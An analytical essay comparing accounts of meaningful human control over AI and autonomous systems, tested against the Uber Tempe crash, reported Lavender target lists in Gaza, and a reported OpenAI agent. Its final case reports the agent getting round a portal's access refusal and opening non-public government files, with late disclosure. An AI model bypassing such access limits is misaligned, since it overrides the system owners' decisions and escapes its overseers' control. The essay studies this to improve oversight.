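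Wood calls a system *will-extending* if people can use it to carry out their own intentions. They must understand it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and know how to narrow the range of possible results. If an officer decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and sends a suitable weapon, each hit on one of those vehicles results from her decision.

A *will-offloading* system leads people to hand their judgement over to it. Wood's example is software that recommends targets to an analyst. Because the recommendation comes first, automation bias can lead the analyst to approve each strike without really deciding anything. Wood doesn't think all such software has this effect, since design and training make a difference.

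This reverses the usual ranking, because a weapon can be under control without supervision, and human approval of every strike may not be enough for control. Similarly, in a hospital, a doctor who sets limits on how a pump adjusts a patient's insulin overnight and then goes home has probably made more of a decision than one who stays at her desk and signs whatever a diagnostic system recommends.

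Wood disagrees with the tracking condition because we control many things that don't respond to moral reasons. He imagines a thermostat that learns to keep his office at what feels to him like 72°F. A colleague whose medical condition makes the cold dangerous is coming to visit. Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. It doesn't track his moral reason to keep the colleague warm, but Wood thinks he still controls it and just forgot to change the setting.

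Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that tracking applies to the whole arrangement of people and devices. A thermostat needn't detect the colleague if its owner knows about them and adjusts the setting. On that reading, Wood's careful tank hunters may well satisfy the tracking condition, because planners who keep the weapon away from farms make the system respond to the farmers' safety. The two accounts therefore agree about many well-planned attacks.

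They differ about careless ones. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but uses it with gross negligence, even though he doesn't control where the bullets land. This view makes it easy to blame the shooter but does little to protect the people below. It also fits poorly with Wood's own requirement that people be able to reasonably foresee what a system will do. An inspector who wants to protect bystanders should apply that requirement to where the bullets land as well as to the gun.

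### Unforeseen circumstances

The strongest objection to control through earlier limits is that the world can change after the last human decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini call such limits "boxed autonomy" and consider them insufficient unless they restrict the area and time so tightly that a human has clearly chosen the target. If a commander fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks, she has chosen the targets, even if the missiles work out between them which one hits which tank. If she marks out an area and a missile searches it for targets, they think the missile makes the choice. The original version of the British Brimstone missile could operate only in this second way. It didn't meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

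Wood answers that nobody ever has full control over outcomes. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing knows that civilians might be inside, but he has still controlled his grenade if they are. Circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. Wood adds that precautions must increase with the distance and time between the decision and its effects. He assumes that armies act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, such as the drone that came to treat slow columns of vehicles as convoys.

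The comparison with the grenade leaves out a large difference in time. Suppose that in any given hour there is a 1% chance that civilians will unexpectedly enter the target area. For a grenade that explodes after five seconds, the chance that they arrive in time to be hit is about 1 in 70,000. The newer version of the Harpy, the munition that circles in search of enemy radars, can fly for up to nine hours, which raises the chance to about 9%. If the commander limits the flight to 20 minutes, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

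These invented figures support Wood, since a simple limit removes most of the danger. But they apply only if the commander knows the hourly risk and it stays the same. An enemy who learns that the weapon targets radars can move one next to a hospital. She based her limits on where the radars used to be, and the weapon can't take account of the hospital.

Wood says that people still author everything brought about by a system that extends their will. That may be so, but people can author an outcome without being at fault for it. If the commander took every reasonable precaution and couldn't have foreseen the move, she may not be culpable for the patients' deaths. The weapon could then be under meaningful human control in Wood's sense and still leave a responsibility gap.

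A working link to an operator could help only if she found out about the hospital in time. If the enemy jams all signals, limiting the weapon to a short flight over a small area may be the best control available. The commander's careful limits are a weaker defence if the army saved money by leaving out a link that would have worked, because with the link, someone could have stopped the attack.

Before launch, an inspector can ask the commander to list the events that would make the attack wrong and name the limit that guards against each. For farmers returning to their fields, the commander might cite the weapon's automatic shutdown at dawn. If she cannot name a limit for a radar that moves next to a hospital, she should shorten the flight, keep a way to recall the weapon or choose a different one.

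## Checking what designers, users, affected people and governments control

A commander who keeps a weapon away from farmland protects the farmers, but they have no say in the limits she sets and may not know about the weapon. The philosopher Scott Robbins wants an assessment of control to include people like them. He takes the phrase "meaningful human control" one word at a time and lists what each word could mean, without defining the whole phrase, to show the many ways people can lose control over AI. He thinks most writers use only one combination of these meanings. For example, he reads Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles for humans as concerning only the quality of an operator's control over what a weapon does.

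### Three readings of "meaningful"

"Meaningful" can describe the human, since not everyone is suited to exercise control. A child can't take over an automated car, and Robbins says he couldn't oversee software that looks for disease in X-rays, because he lacks the training. Uber applied such a standard to its test drivers, who needed a clean driving record and had to pass driving tests and an interview before a three-week course. Uber's operator in Tempe still failed to step in, so choosing a qualified person doesn't guarantee that they will have enough control.

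The word can also describe the control. A well-qualified person may have too little time, like a driver who can't work out what the traffic is doing before a crash, or too little information. Robbins's example of too little information is the case of Eyal Weizman, who directs Forensic Architecture, a group at Goldsmiths, University of London, that investigates human rights abuses. In *The algorithm is watching you*, Weizman says the US embassy emailed him on 12 February 2020, two days before his flight to Miami, to say he had lost his visa waiver. The email gave no reason. According to ArtAsiaPacific's *Forensic Architecture Director Denied Travel To United States* (2020), when he applied for a visa in London, officials said they didn't know the reason either, only that "an algorithm" had flagged him. The Intercept's *Homeland Security Algorithm Revokes U.S. Visa of War Crimes Investigator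 Eyal Weizman* (2020) reports that the Department of Homeland Security used the algorithm.

Robbins argues that even a computer scientist with plenty of time couldn't have checked such a label. Agencies use this software to find patterns that people miss, so a person has no independent way to confirm them. In a statement quoted in Goldsmiths' *Warden urges US to reverse decision over barring of Eyal Weizman*, Weizman says the embassy asked him for fifteen years of travel history, including who had paid for his trips. Robbins notes that his travel and contacts were too sensitive to hand over. Most of these details come from Weizman himself. They don't show whether the official could have overruled the software, but even an official with that authority would have had no basis for using it.

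Finally, "meaningful" can refer to the things that matter in life, such as deciding what is good or beautiful. Robbins accepts that a machine may apply a moral standard more consistently than people do, but he doesn't want it to choose the standard. A simple program could apply a bank's lending rules without fatigue or prejudice. If the bank instead trains software on past loans, the software derives its own rules about who deserves credit, and nobody can read them.

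He also cites a deal between Warner Brothers and Cinelytic, which advertises software to "inform" decisions about which films to make. This example is weaker, because executives can still reject a forecast. We would need to know how often they reject forecasts to tell whether they have given up control over what counts as a good film.

### Two readings of "human"

The "human" in "meaningful human control" may describe a style of control. Chess commentators call some moves "engine moves" because a person would be unlikely to play them. Similarly, a machine might exercise human-like control without any person being in charge. Robbins doubts that this is possible or desirable, but he thinks anyone who uses the phrase should say whether it covers this case.

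More naturally, "human" refers to whoever should hold the control. Robbins discusses four candidates.

*Designers* decide what to build. Google employees objected when their company joined Project Maven, an American military AI programme. Robbins points out that an operator can object only after the weapon exists. Designers also choose the training data. Robbins uploaded a photograph of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whom George Zimmerman shot dead, to the website ImageNet Roulette, which labelled the smiling face "rapist". The site was trained on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million pictures labelled by online workers.

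*Operators* need enough information to check a result and some way to correct it.

*Subjects* are the people a system affects. When Robbins cycles through a city, he often makes eye contact with drivers to check that they have seen him, and changes course if he can't. With an automated car, he can't learn from eye contact with a passenger whether the car has detected him. He finds it odd that cars don't have to carry a light that shows when software is driving. Such a light would warn him, but he still wouldn't know whether the car had detected him. He has lost some control over his own movements, which doesn't depend on being able to steer the car.

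*Governments* decide which systems to allow and on what terms. Robbins thinks the American authorities delegated too much when they let Boeing help certify its own 737 Max, whose crashes killed hundreds of people. He treats the European Union's AI Act as an attempt to keep control, since it bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others.

### Five things to control

The word "control" raises the question of what people should control. Robbins's first answer is the training data. He discusses a skin-cancer classifier that matched or beat dermatologists but did badly on darker skin. He cites a review of publicly available image collections, in which only 10 of the 2,436 images with known skin colour showed darker skin, and only one of those showed the darkest type. These numbers may not describe that classifier's training set, but developers who used those collections would have had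 few images of darker skin to train on.

A doctor who knows about this gap can give the classifier less weight when her patient has dark skin. Robbins also wants designers to collect data that represent the people they intend to serve, and suggests that governments could require outside audits. Ten images are also far too few for a test, because even if a classifier got all ten right, its true error rate on patients with dark skin could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

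People can also control a system's *inputs*. Interviewers aren't allowed to ask a woman whether she plans to have children, but hiring software that reads her social media posts could use the same information without anyone noticing. Control over *outputs* means choosing what a system may do or say. Robbins thinks people should be able to verify an output, and doubts they can when software labels a prisoner as high-risk. If he stays in prison, nobody finds out whether he would have offended again. Researchers could learn something from similar prisoners who were released, but not whether the label was right in his case.

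The last two things are broader. People can control the *contexts* in which they allow AI, much as they keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They can also try to keep control of *the good life*, their own ideas of how to live. Robbins imagines children who force smiles in class so that software will count them as engaged. Each child could control her own face and still be living by a standard that no teacher or parent chose.

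### Who controls what

Robbins lists the people and the things separately. He leaves it to future work to decide which readings apply to a given system. Combining the two lists gives a checklist for an inspector:

| Who | What they can control | What the inspector should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Whether to build the system, its training data, and its possible inputs and outputs | Do they know which people the data leave out, and have they told the buyers? |
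| Users | When to rely on an output and when to correct it | What could they look at, apart from the output itself, to find a mistake? |
| Affected people | How they act around the system, and some of the information it has about them | Do they know it is judging them, and can they challenge a mistake at a reasonable cost? |
| Governments | Which uses to allow, and what duties to impose | Can officials check a company's claims without relying on the company? |

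The table shows more than one failure in Weizman's case. The official had only the label to look at. Weizman learned about the label only when he asked for a visa, and he could not have challenged it without exposing other people. The government used the software and was also the body that should have limited its use. When one organisation has two of these roles, the inspector should look for an outside check, such as a court.

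The good life doesn't have its own row because no single group controls it. A school can decide not to use software that scores smiles, but that won't protect its pupils for long if every employer uses something similar.

### Envelopment

Sometimes nobody can follow a system's reasoning, however much they know about its data. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, argues that such a system can still be acceptable if people restrict its inputs, its outputs and where it operates. He borrows the idea of *envelopment* from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher works well because its makers put a simple machine inside a closed box that suits it. A humanoid robot at the kitchen sink would have to handle whatever was there, and might scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

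To build an envelope, people need to know five things about a system:

1. its training data
2. its boundaries, meaning the physical or virtual situations it may encounter
3. its inputs, including how it combines information from different sensors
4. its function, meaning what it is for
5. its outputs, meaning everything it can do

A system's function often differs from its outputs. A car's function is to take people somewhere, but its outputs include every turn and every use of the brakes.

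If the inputs are unlimited, the outputs have to be harmless. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can only produce legal moves, so Robbins says it would stay harmless even if someone fed it live video from security cameras all over the world. A driverless car also faces endless new situations, but its outputs can kill. Robbins concludes that the car shouldn't operate on open roads, and that if a suitable envelope is too hard to build, people should do without the machine.

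His example of a good envelope is software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It has one kind of input and two possible outputs, so he can go through all four results. A correct alarm may save a life, while a false alarm may send out an ambulance needlessly. If the software correctly raises no alarm, nothing changes. If it misses a cardiac arrest, he says, the patient is no worse off than without the software.

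This last claim is too optimistic. A call handler might miss more once she relies on the software, as the students with a computer aid did in Skitka and colleagues' flight task. So an inspector has to know the possible outputs and also find out how people react to them.

Envelopment resembles the separate lanes that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest for automated cars. They value the lanes because the cars and their surroundings then respond better to people's reasons, while Robbins wants people to know what the machine might do. All three could approve the same road, but a well-understood envelope can contain a machine that nobody has good reason to use. Robbins accepts this and says envelopment is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. An enveloped machine might do its job badly, or its job might be to design a dangerous virus.

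The envelope can also be objectionable. A fully enveloped road system would have no cyclists, pedestrians or human drivers, and Floridi worries that people will adapt their world to suit machines. Elon Musk has made the opposite complaint, that opponents of self-driving cars are "killing people" by delaying a technology that would save lives. Robbins admits that envelopment would rule out Tesla's Autopilot, but doesn't think fewer deaths overall would remove the worry that a car may hit someone for reasons nobody knows. If the cars did prevent many deaths, his position would be hard to defend to the families of people they would have saved.

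He also accepts that envelopment excludes general AI, which must handle many tasks and unlimited inputs. In 2019 he thought this was no loss, because nobody was close to building one. But people now use general-purpose language models and agents for everyday work, so a strict version of the rule would prohibit many of these uses. A looser version could restrict what the system does in each job. For example, the research leader's AI agent could draft refusals to students but leave her to send them.

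### Whether tracking means human-like control

Robbins uses Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account to illustrate human control as a *style* of control. He quotes the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and interprets it as a demand for machines that make human-like decisions. He says a system could meet it without a human taking part in any aspect of a particular decision. He connects it with machine ethics, which tries to give machines moral reasoning, and lists objections to that project, including that machines can't value anything and so can't act for moral reasons. He later calls the account a "very narrow interpretation" of meaningful human control.

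He is right that tracking doesn't require a human to take part in each decision. But a system can behave like a human without tracking anyone's reasons. Suppose a chess program has learned to play exactly like a strong human player. A father wants it to go easy on his daughter, who is just starting out, but it has no setting for this and beats her every time. An older program plays like a machine but responds to his reasons, because he can lower its difficulty.

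The original account supports this answer. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe tracking as a relationship between a system and the reasons of its "designated controller(s)". The controllers have to be human, but the system doesn't have to reason as they do. The level-crossing barrier, for example, works nothing like a human.

Robbins's one footnote to his reading cites Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) on which kind of reasons a system should track. The footnote gives no argument that tracking means human-like control. But Veluwenkamp's own view makes Robbins's reading somewhat more plausible. If a system has to follow normative reasons, and these are the same for everyone, a machine that reliably recognised and followed them could satisfy the tracking condition whatever its owner wanted.

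Even so, that machine might not be under meaningful human control, because the tracing condition also requires a human who understands it and can rightly answer for it. The town's flood barrier failed because there was no such person. Robbins mentions the account's two conditions but discusses only tracking.

This reply leaves two parts of Robbins's complaint unanswered. First, a designer who finished work years ago could satisfy the tracing condition, which is not enough for anyone who thinks a patient is owed a human decision. Second, neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition guarantees any control to the people a system affects. A weapon can track its commander's reasons and have a commander who answers for it, while the people living near the target have no control over it.

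### Giving control to pedestrians and cyclists

Defenders of reason-responsiveness have since tried to include affected people. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) count pedestrians and cyclists among the possible controllers of a traffic system.

They first consider making people easier for cars to deal with, for example by having pedestrians wear a device that buzzes when they are in danger. They object that pedestrians had no choice about whether automated cars arrived, and that the devices would collect a lot of data about where people go. The devices would probably also have to be compulsory to work well. They quote a European expert group, which said that cars should adapt to vulnerable road users rather than the other way round.

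Robbins is more relaxed about a device from a Princeton team that makes pedestrians easier for driverless cars to recognise. He compares it to reflective clothing runners wear at night, though he notes that pedestrians will probably gain little from the cars. A simple reflector wouldn't record anyone's movements, so the privacy objection doesn't apply to it, but the fairness objection does.

Mecacci and colleagues then offer a rule for conflicts, using a zebra crossing as their example. They put the people involved in order:

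1. pedestrians and other vulnerable road users
2. drivers and passengers
3. the vehicle's designers
4. the road authority, which represents the law and society's values

Under a simplified version of the rule, the system responds to the first group on the list whose reasons fit with those of every group below it. If a pedestrian wants to cross lawfully, the car stops, even if its driver would rather keep going. If someone stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, her wishes conflict with the law, so the people in the car decide whether to honk or drive carefully around her. They still can't choose to hit her, because the law protects her too.

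Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge that placing pedestrians before drivers on this list is a moral choice. They consider the objection that pedestrians will always want cars to go more slowly, so drivers will never get their way. They reply that people care about values besides safety, and that a good system could permit some speeding where the risk is low. But a pedestrian who did want every car to slow down would be asking for something lawful, and the rule as stated would seem to give her a veto. They present the rule only as an example, and it would need a way to weigh reasons as well as rank people.

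The tracing condition also causes trouble. According to Mecacci and colleagues, designers should make sure the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the ability, knowledge and awareness to be controllers. Taken literally, this means a car should ignore a four-year-old who wants to cross. It would be better to separate protecting people from giving them control. The car stops for the child because its designers and the law require it to, and the child doesn't have to control anything.

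For adults, they suggest education in how to deal with automated traffic, and call this an expected drawback of sharing control more evenly. But education, much like the wearable devices, would burden people who never asked for the cars. The burden on cyclists would be lighter if cars clearly signaled that they had detected them. An inspector could test this by having cyclists watch approaching cars and predict which ones will give way. If they do no better than chance, the signal hasn't given them any control.

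### Thresholds and conflicts

Robbins's list helps inspectors notice people they would miss by testing only the operator. But it gives no standard for how much control each of them needs. Ten images of darker skin are clearly too few, but the list doesn't help a hospital decide whether 500 would be enough, or whether a warning to doctors could make up for the shortage.

The list also has no rule for cases where more control for one group means less for another. If a border agency published the patterns its software looks for, travellers like Weizman could challenge a mistake, but smugglers could learn how to avoid detection. Two inspectors could therefore fill in the list with the same facts and still disagree about whether the software is under meaningful human control.

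Robbins would reply that there will never be "a one size fits all solution", because systems and their settings differ too much. This is a fair defence against a demand for a single number, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't set one for tracking either. But different standards for different settings can still come from a common method, which Robbins leaves to future research. A building code, for example, requires more fire exits in a hospital than in a small shop, but it includes a method for working out the number for each.

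Later work has hardly engaged with the details of Robbins's analysis. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* cites him only in passing, as one of several writers who show that the concept remains vague and contested in law, and doesn't discuss his reading of tracking. Robbins is friendlier to the rival account than his criticism suggests. He praises Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues for turning tracking and tracing into properties that designers can aim for, and wants someone to do the same for his other readings. For the cyclist, such a property might be that nine out of ten riders can tell, with enough time to brake, whether a car has seen them.

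## What the accounts say about the same three cases

In three recent cases, a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Israeli officers reportedly approved machine-generated targets within seconds, and an AI agent opened files on an Australian government portal without permission. An inspector can apply four tests to each case: the operator test, the reason-responsiveness test (tracking and tracing), a supervision and planning test, and Robbins's checklist. The supervision and planning test requires that people set limits that make the system's effects foreseeable and that someone act if those limits prove wrong.

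The verdicts below come from applying each account to the reported facts. They aren't the verdicts of the accounts' authors unless the text names someone who reached them.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo was approaching at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h), driven by software that Uber was still developing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

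- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar detected Herzberg about 107 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds, it switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each switch made it discard her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it recognised that a collision was imminent. It then held back the brakes for one second, without alerting the operator.
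- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, the operator began to steer away. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h) and killed her.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber designed the software to brake hard after the delay only if this could prevent the crash, not just make it less severe. The company also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

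The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. While it was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Billeaud (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, reports that her lawyers said she was instead looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, while the show played on the passenger seat.

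Uber had also removed two safeguards. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second operator in its test cars. Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

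The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board doesn't assign blame, so the courts had to decide who was criminally responsible. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

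Vasquez does quite well on the operator test if one considers only what she was able to do. She had a clear view of Herzberg, three weeks of training, the authority to take over and working brakes. But to stop before reaching Herzberg, she had to brake within 1.9 seconds of coming out of a bend, less than Zhang and colleagues' average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. Many drivers in those studies were busy with something else, though, whereas Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time.

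The arrangement still fails the operator test because Uber did little to make sure its operators were attentive. It had a camera pointed at each of them but rarely reviewed the videos. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. An inspector who had watched a few ordinary shifts might well have found the same problem.

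The car also fails the tracking condition. A person in the road is a reason to brake whether or not there is a crosswalk, but the car's response depended on the crosswalk and on which label the software gave her. This resembles the program that identified wolves by the snow behind them. Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks, since it trained its operators with motorised dummies that did so. It relied on the operator to respond to a hazard that its software didn't account for.

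It is less clear whether the car met the tracing condition. Someone at Uber designed the braking delay and so must have understood it. But that person may have thought watching the road was Vasquez's job, much as the army's programmers left moral decisions to the commanders. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations, who also served as safety manager, had no experience in safety management. Someone may have both understood the risk and accepted responsibility for it, but nothing in Uber's organisation made this likely.

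Uber planned before it used the car, restricting testing to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 miles an hour and weather without heavy rain or snow. None of these limits protected someone crossing the road at night, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators said they routinely met such people. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's braking on and tested at no more than 25 miles an hour, so better limits had been possible. The planning fails Roorda's standard, which requires planners to know how the system would respond to situations they could expect. Wood's account could instead imply that Uber controlled its car but was grossly negligent, like the person who fires a gun blindly into the air.

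An inspector using Robbins's checklist finds a failure in each of the four groups. The designers left out a common hazard, and the operator wasn't watching the road. Herzberg could see the headlights, and a video shows her looking towards the car about a second before it hit her, but nothing indicated to her that the car had failed to recognise her as a person. Arizona had no process for checking a company's safety plans before allowing testing.

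On every account except Wood's, the car was not under adequate control. The accounts differ on how much Vasquez's unused power to stop it should count. At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer said that without a second employee in the car, the crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor's view fits the idea that people have control if they are able to intervene. If control also requires that they would reliably do so, the car was out of control on any night when its operator was likely to look away, and it was Uber that could have changed this.

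### Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published a long account of Lavender, an AI system they said the Israeli military used to identify people to kill in Gaza. They also shared their material with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). Progressive Hub reports that their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. Nover adds in *Israel's lethal AI* that the officers were anonymous and that, according to the Guardian, Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets.

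According to the journalist Yuval Abraham, quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. It didn't require them to check thoroughly why someone was listed or to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". They would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male, even though they knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

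The military disputes this. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says the computer's output is only advisory and humans still make the key targeting decisions. According to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of the news coverage, the military also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes. Nover notes that the military didn't deny Lavender exists. Since the sources are anonymous and the military contradicts them, every verdict depends on whose description is right.

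If the officers' description is right, the reviews could have caught very few errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, including 10 women. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex rejects the 10 women and approves the other 990 people, 90 of whom were wrongly marked. The error rate falls from 10% to about 9%. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

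The reported practice therefore fails the operator test. A human was in the loop for every strike, but didn't have to look at the information needed to make a decision. This practice corresponds to level 3 on Sharkey's scale. As the military describes it, the practice could pass the test if analysts studied other evidence about each target and were free to reject the target. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected would help settle whether it passes.

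Even if everyone accepted the officers' description, the reason-responsiveness account would give no single verdict. The practice may well have met the tracing condition, because the people who approved it could understand that about one target in ten would be wrong and can rightly be held answerable for going ahead. Whether it met the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. If the army wanted many targets quickly and accepted the errors, the arrangement of software and reviewers responded to the army's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave a similar verdict on the commander who knowingly used an unlawful weapon. If only normative reasons count, as Veluwenkamp thinks, the arrangement fails the condition, because the army had a strong reason not to bomb a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked, and checking his sex couldn't reveal that reason.

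Wood comes close to judging this case, since software that recommends targets is his example of a will-offloading system. Ekelhof would want to know more about the rest of the organisation. Her F-16 pilot couldn't see his target either, but other people had studied it for him. Twenty seconds might be enough for a final check if another team had already confirmed who the person was. According to the officers, nobody had to confirm this thoroughly, so the planning fails too.

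The army decided in advance that it could accept a 10% error rate, and someone could argue that this was control through planning. The decision may make the people who took it culpable, but it concerned a proportion of the list rather than any particular person on it. NATO's procedure requires planners to check that each target is lawful, and they can't do that if they know only the error rate.

Robbins's checklist takes into account the people Lavender marked, who couldn't find out that they had been marked or correct a mistake. As in Weizman's case, the state both used the software and was responsible for limiting its use. However, no army lets enemy fighters appeal against being targeted, and the checklist doesn't specify how much control the people marked should have. An inspector could reasonably ask for an independent review on behalf of civilians whom the software might mistake for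 fighters.

In this case, the officers and the military disagree about what the reviewers did, a factual question that logs or testimony could resolve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict on the commander conflicts with Veluwenkamp's reading because they disagree about a conceptual question, whether control over a system includes control exercised for bad reasons.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

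In June 2026, OpenAI was training models to answer questions about health data and government spending in Australia. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that an agent requested information from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The portal denied it access, but the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this happened on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

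The portal held aggregated statistics rather than individual patients' records. The Australian government says OpenAI became aware of the access in August but didn't notify it until 10 September, 84 days after the event. The notice went to a general email inbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records and that "our models took actions we did not intend".

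The agent fails the operator test on the first of its five questions, whether the relevant facts reach the operator before the harm occurs. If OpenAI learned about the access only in August, nobody there knew for at least six weeks that there was anything to stop, so even an excellent stop button wouldn't have helped.

The agent also fails the tracking condition, because its behaviour responded to the task but didn't respond properly to the refusal of access. Such a refusal is about as clear a sign of what people want as a computer can receive. If an archivist tells a research assistant that some files are closed, the assistant should report that he couldn't find the answer. Unlike in Gaza, the verdict hardly depends on whose reasons count, since the portal's owners didn't want the agent to open the files and OpenAI says it didn't intend this either.

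Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's simple rule, which favours distant reasons over near ones when they conflict, also gives a sensible result here. Finding the answer was the near reason and respecting other people's access restrictions was the more distant one, so the agent should have stopped.

Whether OpenAI met the tracing condition depends on what people there understood in June. If nobody realised the agent might get around a refusal, the training exercise failed the condition before the agent visited any website. If someone realised this and accepted responsibility for the risk, the exercise may have met it. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle the question, because people can know a result is possible without intending it. Accepting responsibility in September also doesn't show that anyone had accepted it in June.

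OpenAI could have prevented the access with fairly simple limits, such as giving the agent saved copies of public web pages or having a separate program end the session as soon as a website refused a request. Whatever limits it used didn't keep the agent out of the files. Wood's defence of limits set beforehand doesn't easily extend to this case, since he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field and this agent was in training on live websites. Nyholm's idea of supervision fits somewhat better. OpenAI eventually discovered the access and can use what it learned to change the next model, though supervision this slow can only prevent a repetition.

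On Robbins's checklist, Services Australia is one of the affected parties. It had some control because it could decide which files to close, but the agent took that away. The agency could have regained some of it by detecting the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to do so. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra. The government was better placed than most victims because its prime minister could complain to OpenAI's chief executive in person. A small charity with a similar portal would have been less likely to find out what had happened.

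Control was lacking on all four accounts, but the delay in telling Australia is relevant to only some of them. It makes no difference to tracking, because the agent would still have ignored the refusal if OpenAI had telephoned Canberra within the hour. Nor does it affect the operator test, which concerns only what someone could do before the harm. On Robbins's checklist the delay is a further failure, because Services Australia couldn't investigate or close the gap without knowing about it. The difference depends on when control ends. If it ends with the machine's action, late disclosure is a separate wrong, but if affected people should have control, late disclosure is a further loss of control.

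### The verdicts side by side

| Test | Tempe test car | Gaza target lists, on the officers' description | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Fails. Vasquez could have stopped the car, but Uber didn't make sure that she was watching. | Fails. Reviewers didn't have to look at the evidence. It could pass on the military's description. | Fails. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the access until August. |
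| Reason-responsiveness | Fails tracking, because the car's response depended on labels and crosswalks. Tracing is doubtful. | Probably meets tracing. Tracking depends on whose reasons count. | Fails tracking, because the agent got around a refusal. Tracing depends on what people knew in June. |
| Supervision and planning | Fails, because the limits ignored a known hazard. On Wood's account, Uber arguably had control and used it negligently. | Fails, because nobody had to check each target thoroughly. It could pass on the military's description. | Fails. The limits didn't hold, and supervision came weeks late. |
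| Robbins's checklist | Failures by designers, operator and government, and too little information for the pedestrian. | Reviewers had no real check, people on the list had no control, and the state oversaw itself. | The designers didn't contain the agent, and the affected agency learned of the access 84 days later. |

The accounts reach similar verdicts but would lead to different repairs. In Tempe, someone using the operator test would start by monitoring Vasquez's attention, while someone using tracking would start with the software, which kept discarding its record of where Herzberg had been.

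Abbink and colleagues list machine speed among the main reasons people lose control, along with opaque software and the large number of people involved. Speed explains less of these three cases than one might expect from this list. An attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to react, and Uber had decided to hold back the brakes for one of the last 1.2 seconds. In Gaza, nothing in the officers' description suggests that Lavender forced anyone to finish a review in 20 seconds. OpenAI took weeks to discover what its agent had done. In each case people could have allowed more time for a human decision, or used the time they had better, though this would have meant testing fewer cars, attacking fewer targets or training models more slowly.

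Abbink and colleagues also describe what people ask after a harmful event: whether the organisation should have prevented the errors, whether it should have designed or deployed the system differently, whether the user should have intervened, and whether the law should have forbidden the system. Each account gives priority to some of these questions because it puts control in different hands and at a different time:

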